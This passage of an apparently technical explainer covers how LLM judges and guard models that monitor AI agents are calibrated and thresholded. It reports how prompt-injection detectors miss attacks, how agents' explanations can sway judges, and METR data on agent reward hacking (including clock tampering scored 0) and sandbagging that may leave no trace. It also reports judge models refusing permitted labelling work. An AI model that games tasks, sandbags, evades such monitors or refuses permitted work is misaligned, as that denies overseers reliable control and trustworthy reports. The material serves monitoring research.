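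A judge could correctly flag a conversation as dangerous without working out exactly what the user wanted, so the error rates for stating the purpose are not rates of missed violations. GPT-4.1 also graded somewhat generously. On the 300 labelled cases, about 18% of the answers that passed the cut-off were wrong according to the human labels. All six models date from 2025. Still, some actions break a policy only because of their purpose, and a judge that confidently misreads that purpose will give those actions a confidently low violation score.

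### Hostile text that the agent reads

An agent working for an honest user may open an email or a web page that contains instructions meant to redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. Biswas tested what happens when an operator sets a detector's threshold on clean data and leaves it there. The threshold flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts. Biswas then applied it to emails and tables with a hostile instruction inside. One of the detectors was a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to act as a judge and scored by the probability of its label token:

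| Where the attack appears | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a standalone prompt | 31.2% | 1.0% | 0.96 |
| In a document, adding harmful content | 46.7% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
| In a document, changing the model's task | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

The judge still ranked most attacks above most harmless documents, but it scored both much lower than before, so the old threshold was too high. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, the ranking itself had failed. An operator with some labelled documents could lower the threshold and catch more attacks, although the judge's AUROC of 0.91 doesn't determine how many it would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate. The judge also missed more attacks inside documents when the hostile text targeted it as well as the agent, with the miss rate rising from 71% to 81%.

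Biswas also tested three small dedicated detectors and stresses how confident they were in their misses, which had an average "safe" confidence of at least 0.99. This is less striking given the detectors' thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028, because any attack they missed had to have a "safe" confidence above 0.97.

A better illustration is Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta with 86 million parameters. Its low ECE of 6.2% on documents with harmful content added is misleading, because only 7.2% of the documents contained an attack, so a detector that scored everything 0 would have had an ECE of 7.2%. The attacks got an average score of 0.09, but the detector still caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. Like the low-scoring judge in the first section, it was useful even though its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities.

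Biswas ran the injections against two models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. The injections that the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught, so the detectors were not missing only weak attacks.

False-alarm rates also changed, even without an adversary. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts when Biswas set its threshold, but 40% of harmless emails and tables. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that detectors for attacks on chatbots may stay within a false-alarm limit on curated harmless prompts but exceed it on real users' messages at the same threshold.

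### An agent's account of its own action

An agent's explanations could sway a judge that reads them, which is one reason Anthropic keeps the agent's prose out of its judge's input. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It found that showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer changed how often the judge passed the answer, and that the reasoning could mislead the judge whether or not the judge had written it.

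A judge's assessment can also depend on how the action is presented. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports that models more often failed to report risky coding and tool-use actions when the actions appeared as their own earlier turns in the conversation than when a user presented the same actions in a fresh conversation. Simply telling the model that it had produced the action did not have this effect. A calibration test on stored examples usually uses a fresh conversation, so it can make an agent that checks its own work look safer than it is.

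The most careful test, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), randomly varied whether judges saw a coding agent's closing message alongside its proposed fix. Seeing the message did not make any of the three judges accept more fixes that failed the software's tests. But these were ordinary closing messages from agents with no reason to deceive anyone, so the result is mildly reassuring about honest agents and leaves open how much a deceptive agent could influence the judges.

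Li found that the judges' errors depended on which agent they were judging. In a follow-up with eight agent configurations, judges accepted failed fixes more often when the agent was more capable (the rank correlation averaged 0.94). One likely reason is that a better agent's failures look more like successes. The bad outputs that remain are the ones that are hard to recognise, as they would be if someone had selected fixes to fool the judge, though nobody did so in this experiment.

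Old calibration data made matters worse. The standard correction estimates the true success rate as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - a}{b - a}$$

where $q$ is the share of fixes the judge accepts, $a$ is the share of failed fixes it accepts, and $b$ is the share of working fixes it accepts. Suppose that for the old agent $a$ was 0.3 and $b$ was 0.7. If the judge accepts 4 percentage points more of the new agent's fixes only because its failures look better, the correction divides those 4 points by 0.4 and turns them into an error of 10. In Li's data, correcting the new version's results with the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may be noise, because the division magnifies sampling error as well. Li's advice is to label a sample of the current outputs of both versions before relying on the judge to compare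 them.

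## Correcting a miscalibrated score

An operator can often turn badly calibrated scores into usable probabilities without changing the judge. People label whether some actions are violations, the operator fits a formula that converts scores into observed violation rates, and software applies the formula to every later score. Most of these formulas work with odds. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and odds of 9 convert back to a probability of 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

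### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number $T$, the temperature:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right), \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score, $s'$ is the corrected score, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, which counteracts overconfidence.

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.20. Dividing the log-odds by $T = 2$ gives 1.10, which corresponds to odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75. The same calculation changes 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.1 to 0.25, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

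The operator chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled actions. Suppose 100 actions scored 0.9 and 75 of them were violations. The average log loss is 0.655 at $T = 1$, 0.562 at $T = 2$ and 0.576 at $T = 3$. The best temperature is 2, which changes the score from 0.9 to 0.75, the observed violation rate.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image and document classifiers. It cut the ECE of one 100-class image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with more than 10,000 parameters raised the same model's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the labelled set. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples and the later data come from the same distribution, which is a strong assumption for an agent's judge.

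Temperature scaling cannot help a judge that overstates risk across the whole scale, because it lowers high scores and raises low ones. It also doesn't change any decision made at a threshold of 0.5.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a shift. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier:

$$s' = \sigma(az + b)$$

The slope $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, and $b$ raises or lowers all the scores. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.29 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.04. The operator again chooses both numbers by minimising log loss.

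Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to classifier scores in 2002, assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The software sorts the labelled actions by score and writes 1 for each violation and 0 for each harmless action. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it continues until the values never fall. Five actions show how this works:

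| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but here it assigns certainty based on only two actions. It also gives 0.7 and 0.9 the same corrected score, so a threshold can no longer separate them. More labels reduce both problems. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested corrections on the combined scores of several judges and found that Platt scaling was the most robust default, while isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores.

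### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labels. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed the language model GPT-3 two labelled film reviews and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". The model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although the input contained no sentiment at all. They treated the excess over 50% as a bias of the prompt and removed it by dividing each label's probability by its probability on the empty input. With two labels, this is a division of odds:

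$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \Big/ \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the score of the empty input. For GPT-3, $s_0$ is 0.618, which gives odds of 0.618/0.382 = 1.62. Dividing by these odds lowers a review scored 80% positive from odds of 4 to odds of 2.47, or 71%. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift that comes from the empty input instead of from labels.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to make GPT-3 more accurate, which they note is a different goal from statistical calibration. They also assume that an empty input should get equal probability for each label. That is reasonable for film reviews, but an empty request breaks no policy, so a judge is right to give it a violation score near 0.

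### How much the corrections helped guard models

Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling and contextual calibration to their nine guard models. They chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 requests, and used it on all the other data sets. They used a single space as the empty input for contextual calibration. The table gives average ECE in percent.

| Guard | Requests: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
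|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
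| HarmBench (Llama) | | | | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | | | | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | | | | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration lowered the ECE of five of the six guards by 0.2 to 2.9 points on requests, but raised WildGuard's by 9.7 points. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 points on responses, but raised MD-Judge's by 3.1 points. These reductions are small for guards whose ECE started well above 10%.

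When the input was a single space, WildGuard gave it a violation score of 0.5%, so the correction multiplied the odds of every later score by 199. A score of 1% became 67%. This reduced the ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two data sets that contain only harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where 69% of the requests are harmless.

Those two all-harmful sets also make the other guards' results look better, since any correction that raises scores appears to help on them. On the five sets that contain both kinds of request, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of only two of the six guards. This makes it a poor choice for an agent's judge, which scores almost only harmless actions. The same caution applies to the adversarial requests, where contextual calibration lowered five guards' ECE, but the best guard's ECE was still 26%.

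Responses pose a further problem because the guard reads two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that a model asked whether one text follows from another may not treat two copies of "N/A" as neutral, because they match. It instead estimates the bias from the model's average prediction on a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. When Liu and colleagues tried this on requests, the average ECE rose for all six guards. They suspect the cause is the uneven mix of labels in the test sets, and the mix in agent traffic is far more uneven. If a judge's average score is 0.002, this correction multiplies the odds by about 500 and turns a score of 0.002 into 0.5.

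A few labeled examples from the target data set helped more than any of the methods above did on average. With a temperature chosen on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix requests fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from XSTest. For Llama Guard 3 on responses, the temperature from WildGuardMix lowered the ECE from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the one from XSTest raised it to 13.0%.

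### Correcting for a changed base rate

As the LLaDA-Guard example showed, scores that assume half of all cases are violations overstate the risk when violations are rare. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. If $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. The base-rate odds are 1 on the half-and-half test set and 1/999 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The corrected odds are therefore 9/999, or about 0.009, so the true probability of a violation is about 0.9%. An action needs a score of 0.999, or original odds of 999, to reach a true probability of 50%. A test set with 1,000 harmless actions cannot confirm odds that extreme, because at most about one of those actions should score that high.

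The correction is valid if the judge scores violations in the new traffic the way it scored violations in the test set, and likewise for harmless actions. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes this condition as a change in how common each class is, with no change in what its members look like. The condition fails if an adversary picks violations that score low. It also fails if the test set is full of harmless actions that look alarming, because routine file listings in the new traffic will score lower than those actions did. The formula then underestimates the probability that an action scored 0.9 is a violation.

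*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any earlier miscalibration also carries over, with the same error in log-odds. If only 75% of the actions scored 0.9 in the test set were violations, the true odds there were 3, not the 9 implied by the score, so both the old and the new odds are three times too high.

The operator also has to know the new base rate. In 2002, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a way to estimate it without labels. The software starts with the old base rate as its estimate and uses it to correct the new scores. It then averages the corrected scores to get a better estimate, corrects the uncorrected scores again with that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

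Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this method in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of whether corrections still work when the domain changes. Their judges estimated the probability that an answer was right in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. On constructed data in which only the base rate changed, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and knowing the true base rate would have lowered it to 0.173. On real changes of domain, it made the scores worse in 49% of cases. The method had only 16 unlabelled scores each time, but the larger problem was probably that more than the base rate had changed.

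Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data alone. Suppose every new case looks the same and gets the same score, and the share of positive cases could be either 25% or 75%. A method without labels must return the same number either way, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of the two rates. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) uses a few unlabelled examples to recognise the type of traffic and adjust confidence to match, but this works only if the new traffic resembles a type covered in training.

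### Correcting a total

Operators often want to know what share of an agent's actions are violations. The share of actions that the judge flags is a biased answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In the first section's table of 10,000 actions, the software intervened on 2.78%, but only 1% were violations. The standard correction from the previous section, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, recovers the true figure from the flagged share, the 2% false-alarm rate and the 80% recall:

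$$\frac{0.0278 - 0.02}{0.80 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges. They estimate the two error rates from a small set of human-labelled cases and derive a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 200 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never contained it.

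The method corrects totals but not individual decisions. It shows that the 10,000 actions contain about 100 violations, but not which of the 278 flagged actions were harmless or which unflagged actions should have been stopped.

The correction also needs many labels when violations are rare. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases give an interval 10 percentage points wide, which is too wide to measure a rate of 1%. Their variance formula implies that measuring the 1% in the table to within a quarter of a point would take more than 19,000 labelled harmless actions. People could get the same precision by labelling about 6,000 randomly chosen actions and counting the violations. Lee and colleagues found that human labelling alone was also more precise for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The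 correction did better with GPT-4.1 mini on an easier benchmark.

The labelled set can have a different base rate from live traffic, an advantage over several other methods, but the judge's recall and false-alarm rate must be the same in both. The coding-agent study in the previous section showed what can happen when an operator reuses one agent version's error rates for another.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correction made the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so error rates pooled across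 the two models, or borrowed from one of them, did not fit both.

Fiedler recommends a method called PPI++, which starts from each model's human-labelled rate and gives less weight to a worse judge. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing correction does not change the ranking of actions, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged and cannot separate tied scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting judges' ratings on a five-point scale to match human ratings. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after adjustment.

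So if an operator corrects the scores and moves the threshold to match, the software stops the same actions as before. Correction helps when the threshold is meant as a probability, as in "stop anything with at least a 20% chance of being a violation". An operator who only wants a certain false-alarm rate can set the threshold on the raw scores, and conformal methods, which the next section covers, can provide a guarantee on that rate.

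If the threshold stays put, better probabilities can lead to worse decisions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, software accepted an answer when its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained at a fixed cost. Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. (A later section describes a critic model whose calibration likewise did not help.)

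The labels used for the fit should also match the decision. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted judges' quality ratings until their average was almost exactly right, but the share of ratings above an acceptance threshold was still wrong by a median of 10.7 points. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced that error to 0.1 points or less. A constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so matching the overall share is little evidence that the judge is useful. For an agent's judge, the operator should fit the scores to whether each action was a violation, not to a rating of its severity.

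A judge that returns only a verdict has no score to rescale. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was right. On 13 data sets not used in training, the best model had an ECE of 20.6%.

### Fitting with few labels

Violations are so rare that a random sample is a poor basis for any of these fits. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no violations. Platt scaling would then push every score towards 0.

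Sampling by score is more efficient. Of the 10,000 actions in the table, an operator could label all 278 that were flagged and a random 500 of the 9,722 that ran. Each of those 500 should count about 19 times in the fit, because it represents that many actions. The 278 labels give a good estimate of precision. The miss rate stays uncertain because only 20 of the 9,722 actions are violations, so a sample of 500 will contain one on average and often none.

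How many labels are enough depends on how flexible the correction is:

- With 16 labels from the new domain, temperature scaling improved the Brier score in 91% of Afrin and Shihab's cases. Platt scaling fitted on a different domain improved or preserved it in only 66%. The average ECE was still 25%, down from 39%.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that a linear correction with two parameters was unreliable with fewer than about 40 labelled examples. Putting the examples in the judge's prompt worked better.
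- *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one based on a neural network. The linear correction was better overall with 100 labels, and the flexible one won on every measure with 1,500.

These studies measured the correctness or quality of answers, where both good and bad cases are easy to find. But sixteen random agent actions would almost certainly all be harmless. For monitoring agents, the number of labelled violations therefore matters more than the total number of labels. With only a few dozen labelled violations, an operator should probably not fit more parameters than the two in Platt scaling.

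### Refitting after a change

A correction is fitted to one judge, with one prompt, scoring one agent's actions, and should be refitted when any of these changes. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that even an unchanged judge can drift away from human assessments if users or policies change. It proposes revising the judge's prompt repeatedly, which restored performance for two judges. A new prompt can change the scale of the scores, so the operator should refit the correction after each revision.

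Some methods update the correction continuously. Subasic and colleagues refit theirs after each new human label. Their correction replaces a judge's rating with the human rating at the same rank. For example, if 30% of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower and 30% of people's are 2 or lower, a 4 becomes a 2. With yes-or-no labels, this method would only make the number of flagged actions match the number of violations, so it would not produce a probability. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) tested a method for probabilities on a stream of 200,000 images in which 20% of the labels flipped after the halfway point. Recalibration slightly improved the Brier score as well as the calibration. An agent's operator learns the true label of far fewer cases, so updates would be much slower.

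Routine labelling is a more practical way to notice a change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that checks the text shown with recommendations. Each week, people label about 300 items, spread across the judge's possible decisions and weighted toward new material. The team then compares how closely the judge and each rater agree with the majority label. The judge's agreement stayed within the range of the human raters throughout a large trial, so the team did not retune it.

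A fresh sample can show that something has changed without showing what. *Who Drifted* (2026) therefore adds a set of human-labelled items that the judge rescores at intervals. Because these items never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge, for example after a provider updates the model without notice. If the scores shift only on live traffic, the agent or its tasks have changed, and the operator needs new labels from that traffic.

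## Setting the threshold between missed violations and needless interruptions

Even with well-calibrated scores, an operator has to decide how much risk to accept before the software stops an action. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed violation and a needless interruption each cause and, in practice, on how many alarms people have time to read.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is a violation, $c_M$ the cost of a missed violation and $c_I$ the cost of a needless interruption. Letting the action run has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Stopping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_I$, because stopping a real violation wastes nothing. The software should therefore intervene when

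$$(1-p)\,c_I \le p\,c_M, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad p \ge \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_M}$$

Charles Elkan wrote about choosing thresholds from unequal costs in 2001, for classifiers in general.

Suppose a needless interruption wastes five minutes of an engineer's time and a wrongly deleted branch takes eight and a quarter hours to restore. The missed violation then wastes 99 times as much time as the interruption, so the threshold is $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. An action at this threshold is 99% likely to be harmless. Stopping 100 such actions wastes 99 times five minutes and prevents, on average, one repair of the same total length, so stopping them loses as much time as letting them run.

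This rule uses the score as a probability, so miscalibration near the threshold directly worsens decisions. Suppose a judge gives each of 10,000 actions a score of 0.005, and the software lets them run because the threshold is 0.01. The table shows the total harm from each choice, measured in needless interruptions.

| | If 0.5% are violations, as scored | If 3% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Let all 10,000 run | 4,950 | 29,700 |
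| Stop all 10,000 | 9,950 | 9,700 |

If the scores are right, letting the actions run has a lower expected loss than stopping them. If the true rate is 3%, letting them run has a higher expected loss, by the equivalent of 20,000 interruptions, or two per action. In general, putting an action on the wrong side of the threshold $t$ adds $(c_I + c_M)\,|p - t|$ to the expected loss. With these values of $c_I$ and $c_M$, a score that is too low can add the equivalent of up to 99 interruptions, compared with at most one for a score that is too high, so the operator should worry most about violations among the actions that score just below the threshold. A few hundred labels will usually reveal an error as large as the one in the table, since 300 actions scored 0.005 should contain one or two violations if the scores are right, but about nine if the true rate is 3%.

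The costs are usually guesses too, but moderate errors in them matter less. If a missed violation costs 49 interruptions instead of 99, the threshold should be 0.02 rather than 0.01, and the software needlessly stops actions with a risk between 1% and 2%. Each of these mistakes costs at most half an interruption. $c_I$ should also include the effect of a needless interruption on the rest of the run, which the next section covers.

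### Different costs for different actions and interventions

A single threshold is appropriate only if every violation does equal damage. If reading a file outside the project does as much harm as 9 needless interruptions, and deleting a production database does as much as 999, their thresholds should be 0.1 and 0.001. Software can usually recognise the type of command and apply a separate threshold to each. This works better than asking the judge for a single number that combines probability and severity, because the operator can still check the probability against labels.

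Handing an action to a person changes the formula, because review takes the person's time even when the action turns out to be a violation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for this case, under which a model should hand over a decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c_\ell / c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's time and $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action. With a cost ratio of 99, this rule gives a threshold of 1.01% and the earlier formula gives 1%, but with a ratio of 4 the thresholds are 25% and 20%. The rule assumes that the person always decides correctly. If a reviewer catches only half of the violations, each review prevents half as much damage, and the threshold should double.

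When the software can allow, block or ask a person, it needs two thresholds. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a needless block 10 and a missed violation 990, and let $p$ be the probability that an action is a violation. Asking has a lower expected loss than allowing when $990p$ exceeds 1, or $p$ is above about 0.001, and a lower expected loss than blocking when $10(1-p)$ exceeds 1, or $p$ is below 0.9. Without a reviewer, the software would block everything from 0.01 upward. If reviews are reliable and their loss is small, the reviewer should therefore see nearly all the actions that the software would otherwise block, and some that it would otherwise allow.

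### Three rules that leave out the costs

Operators may not know the costs, or may have a limit that matters more. Three other rules are in use:

- A false-alarm budget: use the lowest threshold that stops no more than a fixed share of harmless actions, such as 5%.
- A reviewing capacity: send people the highest-scoring actions, up to the number they can read.
- The highest F1: use the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled data.

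A hypothetical judge shows how much these rules can differ. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 100,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. It gives a score of 0.60 to 50 actions, 0.10 to 300, 0.02 to 1,000, 0.005 to 2,000 and about 0.0001 to the rest. In the cost column, a missed violation counts as much as 99 interruptions.

| Lowest score stopped | Actions stopped | Violations caught | False-alarm rate | F1 | Cost | Rule that chooses it |
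|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 | 0.02% | 0.40 | 6,950 | Highest F1 |
| 0.10 | 350 | 60 | 0.3% | 0.27 | 4,250 | Capacity of 500 reviews |
| 0.02 | 1,350 | 80 | 1.3% | 0.11 | 3,250 | Cost rule |
| 0.005 | 3,350 | 90 | 3.3% | 0.05 | 4,250 | False-alarm budget of 5% |

Maximizing F1 is the worst way to choose the threshold here. F1 equals twice the number of violations caught, divided by the number of actions stopped plus the number of violations. Stopping one more action with risk $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $p$ is greater than half the current F1. For a calibrated judge, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the best F1, or 0.2 in this example, where the best F1 is 0.4. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.2 is right if a missed violation is four times as bad as an interruption. A better judge with a best F1 of 0.8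 would have a threshold of 0.4, which is right if a missed violation is only 1.5 times as bad. But the damage from a deleted branch does not depend on the quality of the judge, so F1 is a poor basis for deciding when to intervene, though it may be useful for ranking models.

If reviewers can read 500 actions a day, reading the highest-scoring ones first is a sensible use of their time. But they will read 500 whether there are 10 violations that day or 1,000. The software also can't wait until the end of the day to find the 500 highest scores, because each agent is waiting for an answer. It has to use a threshold based on earlier traffic, so the number of alarms will vary from day to day.

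### Which rules need calibrated scores

Suppose the same judge reported a tenth of each score, so that 0.60 became 0.06 and 0.10 became 0.01. The cost rule would stop 350 actions instead of 1,350, and the total cost would rise from 3,250 to 4,250. The other three rules would stop the same actions, because they depend only on how the judge ranks the actions. An operator with enough labelled violations can avoid this problem by computing the total cost at each threshold, as in the table, and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. This needs no calibration, but the labelled set must have the same base rate as live traffic or the operator must reweight it.

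A false-alarm budget needs the least data because it requires no labelled violations. The operator sorts the scores of 1,000 harmless actions and sets the threshold at the tenth highest, so that the software stops 1% of them. The true false-alarm rate will probably lie between 0.5% and 1.7%, since only ten actions determine the threshold. When violations are very rare, the operator can skip most of the labelling and set the threshold using all actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is a violation and the software stops the highest-scoring 1% of all actions, its false-alarm rate must be between 0.9% and 1%.

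The method works only if the judge's scores are fine enough to have a threshold at that point. Scores that a judge states as numbers, or gives after reasoning in writing, are often too coarse. The method also requires a stable population. The prompt-injection detector that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and 40% of harmless emails and tables had a threshold of this kind. A false-alarm budget also doesn't limit misses. A judge that ranks actions at random can meet a 1% budget, but it will catch only 1% of violations.

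### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Precision falls as violations become rarer, as in the first section's example. A recall of 90% with a false-alarm rate of 1% would be an excellent result for most of the judges described so far. But if 1 in 1,000 actions is a violation, then in 100,000 actions the software stops 90 violations and 999 harmless actions, so the precision is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

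About eleven of every twelve interventions are mistakes. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%.

A threshold can be right even when precision is low. Suppose a missed violation is as harmful as 99 needless interruptions. Running all 100,000 actions unchecked would then do as much harm as 9,900 interruptions, while the judge's 10 misses and 999 false alarms do as much as 1,989. If violations were a hundred times rarer, the unchecked actions would contain one violation, equivalent to 99 interruptions, but the judge would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. At this threshold, the judge does more harm than good once violations are rarer than about 1 in 8,900 actions. An operator whose agents improve may therefore need to raise the threshold, even if the judge's scores are as good as ever.

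### Operating points measured on agent runs

METR, which evaluates AI models, built the MALT data set to test its own monitors and released it in October 2025. It contains 10,919 records of agent runs on software and research tasks. The two most important kinds of misbehaviour in it are reward hacking, where the agent cheats to get a good score on its task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs worse than it can. The data include 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. Most of the sandbagging comes from a model instructed to misbehave, and METR then edited mentions of the instructions out of its reasoning. METR tested the monitors only on runs that people had reviewed, including 1,014 harmless ones.

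Each judge read a run in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best judges had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR based the threshold on reviewing capacity, estimating that its researchers could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

The 87% is based on about 100 examples of reward hacking, so its margin of error is six or seven percentage points. The prompted sandbagging may also be easier to spot than unprompted sandbagging. METR notes that the cases are often obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no trace in the record of a run. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judges made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking but made them worse at detecting sandbagging.

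A false positive rate of 5% suits researchers who read flagged runs afterwards, but an automatic stop at that threshold would halt one in twenty harmless runs. If 1 in 100 runs contained reward hacking, the software would catch 87 cases in every 10,000 runs and raise 495 false alarms, for a precision of 15%. Setting a stricter threshold was also difficult, because most judges gave scores at the ends of the scale and few in between. In one run, an agent tampered with the clock to make its program seem a thousand times faster. The judge gave that run a 0, so any threshold low enough to stop it would have stopped every run.

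Newer judges improved more at detecting reward hacking than at detecting sandbagging. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in October 2026 with judges that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. Recall on sandbagging barely rose despite a year of rapid progress in models, which fits METR's view that the evidence is sometimes missing from the record. Hall and Thompson consider such judges very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet adequate where an operator must catch almost every case.

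They also found that two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records when given METR's original prompt. A judge that refuses returns no score to compare with a threshold. The operator must decide in advance whether the software treats a missing score as a pass or a stop. Those cases should then be counted in the miss rate or the false-alarm rate accordingly.

The cost rule can also help an operator choose between monitoring systems. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares a language model that audits every run in full with cheaper systems that use rules to decide when to call the model. The tests used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs.

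| System | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The untuned rules miss more unsafe runs and raise more false alarms than the full audit, so they are worse however the two errors are weighted, although they use fewer tokens. The choice between the full audit and the tuned rules depends on the share of runs that are unsafe. The full audit catches 8.7 percentage points more of the unsafe runs than the tuned rules do, but it also flags 5.9 points more of the safe ones. If one missed unsafe run is as bad as 99 false alarms, the full audit is better when more than about 1 in 150 runs is unsafe. Below that rate, the tuned rules are better, even before counting that they use two-thirds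 fewer tokens.

### Twenty-two judges with no threshold to move

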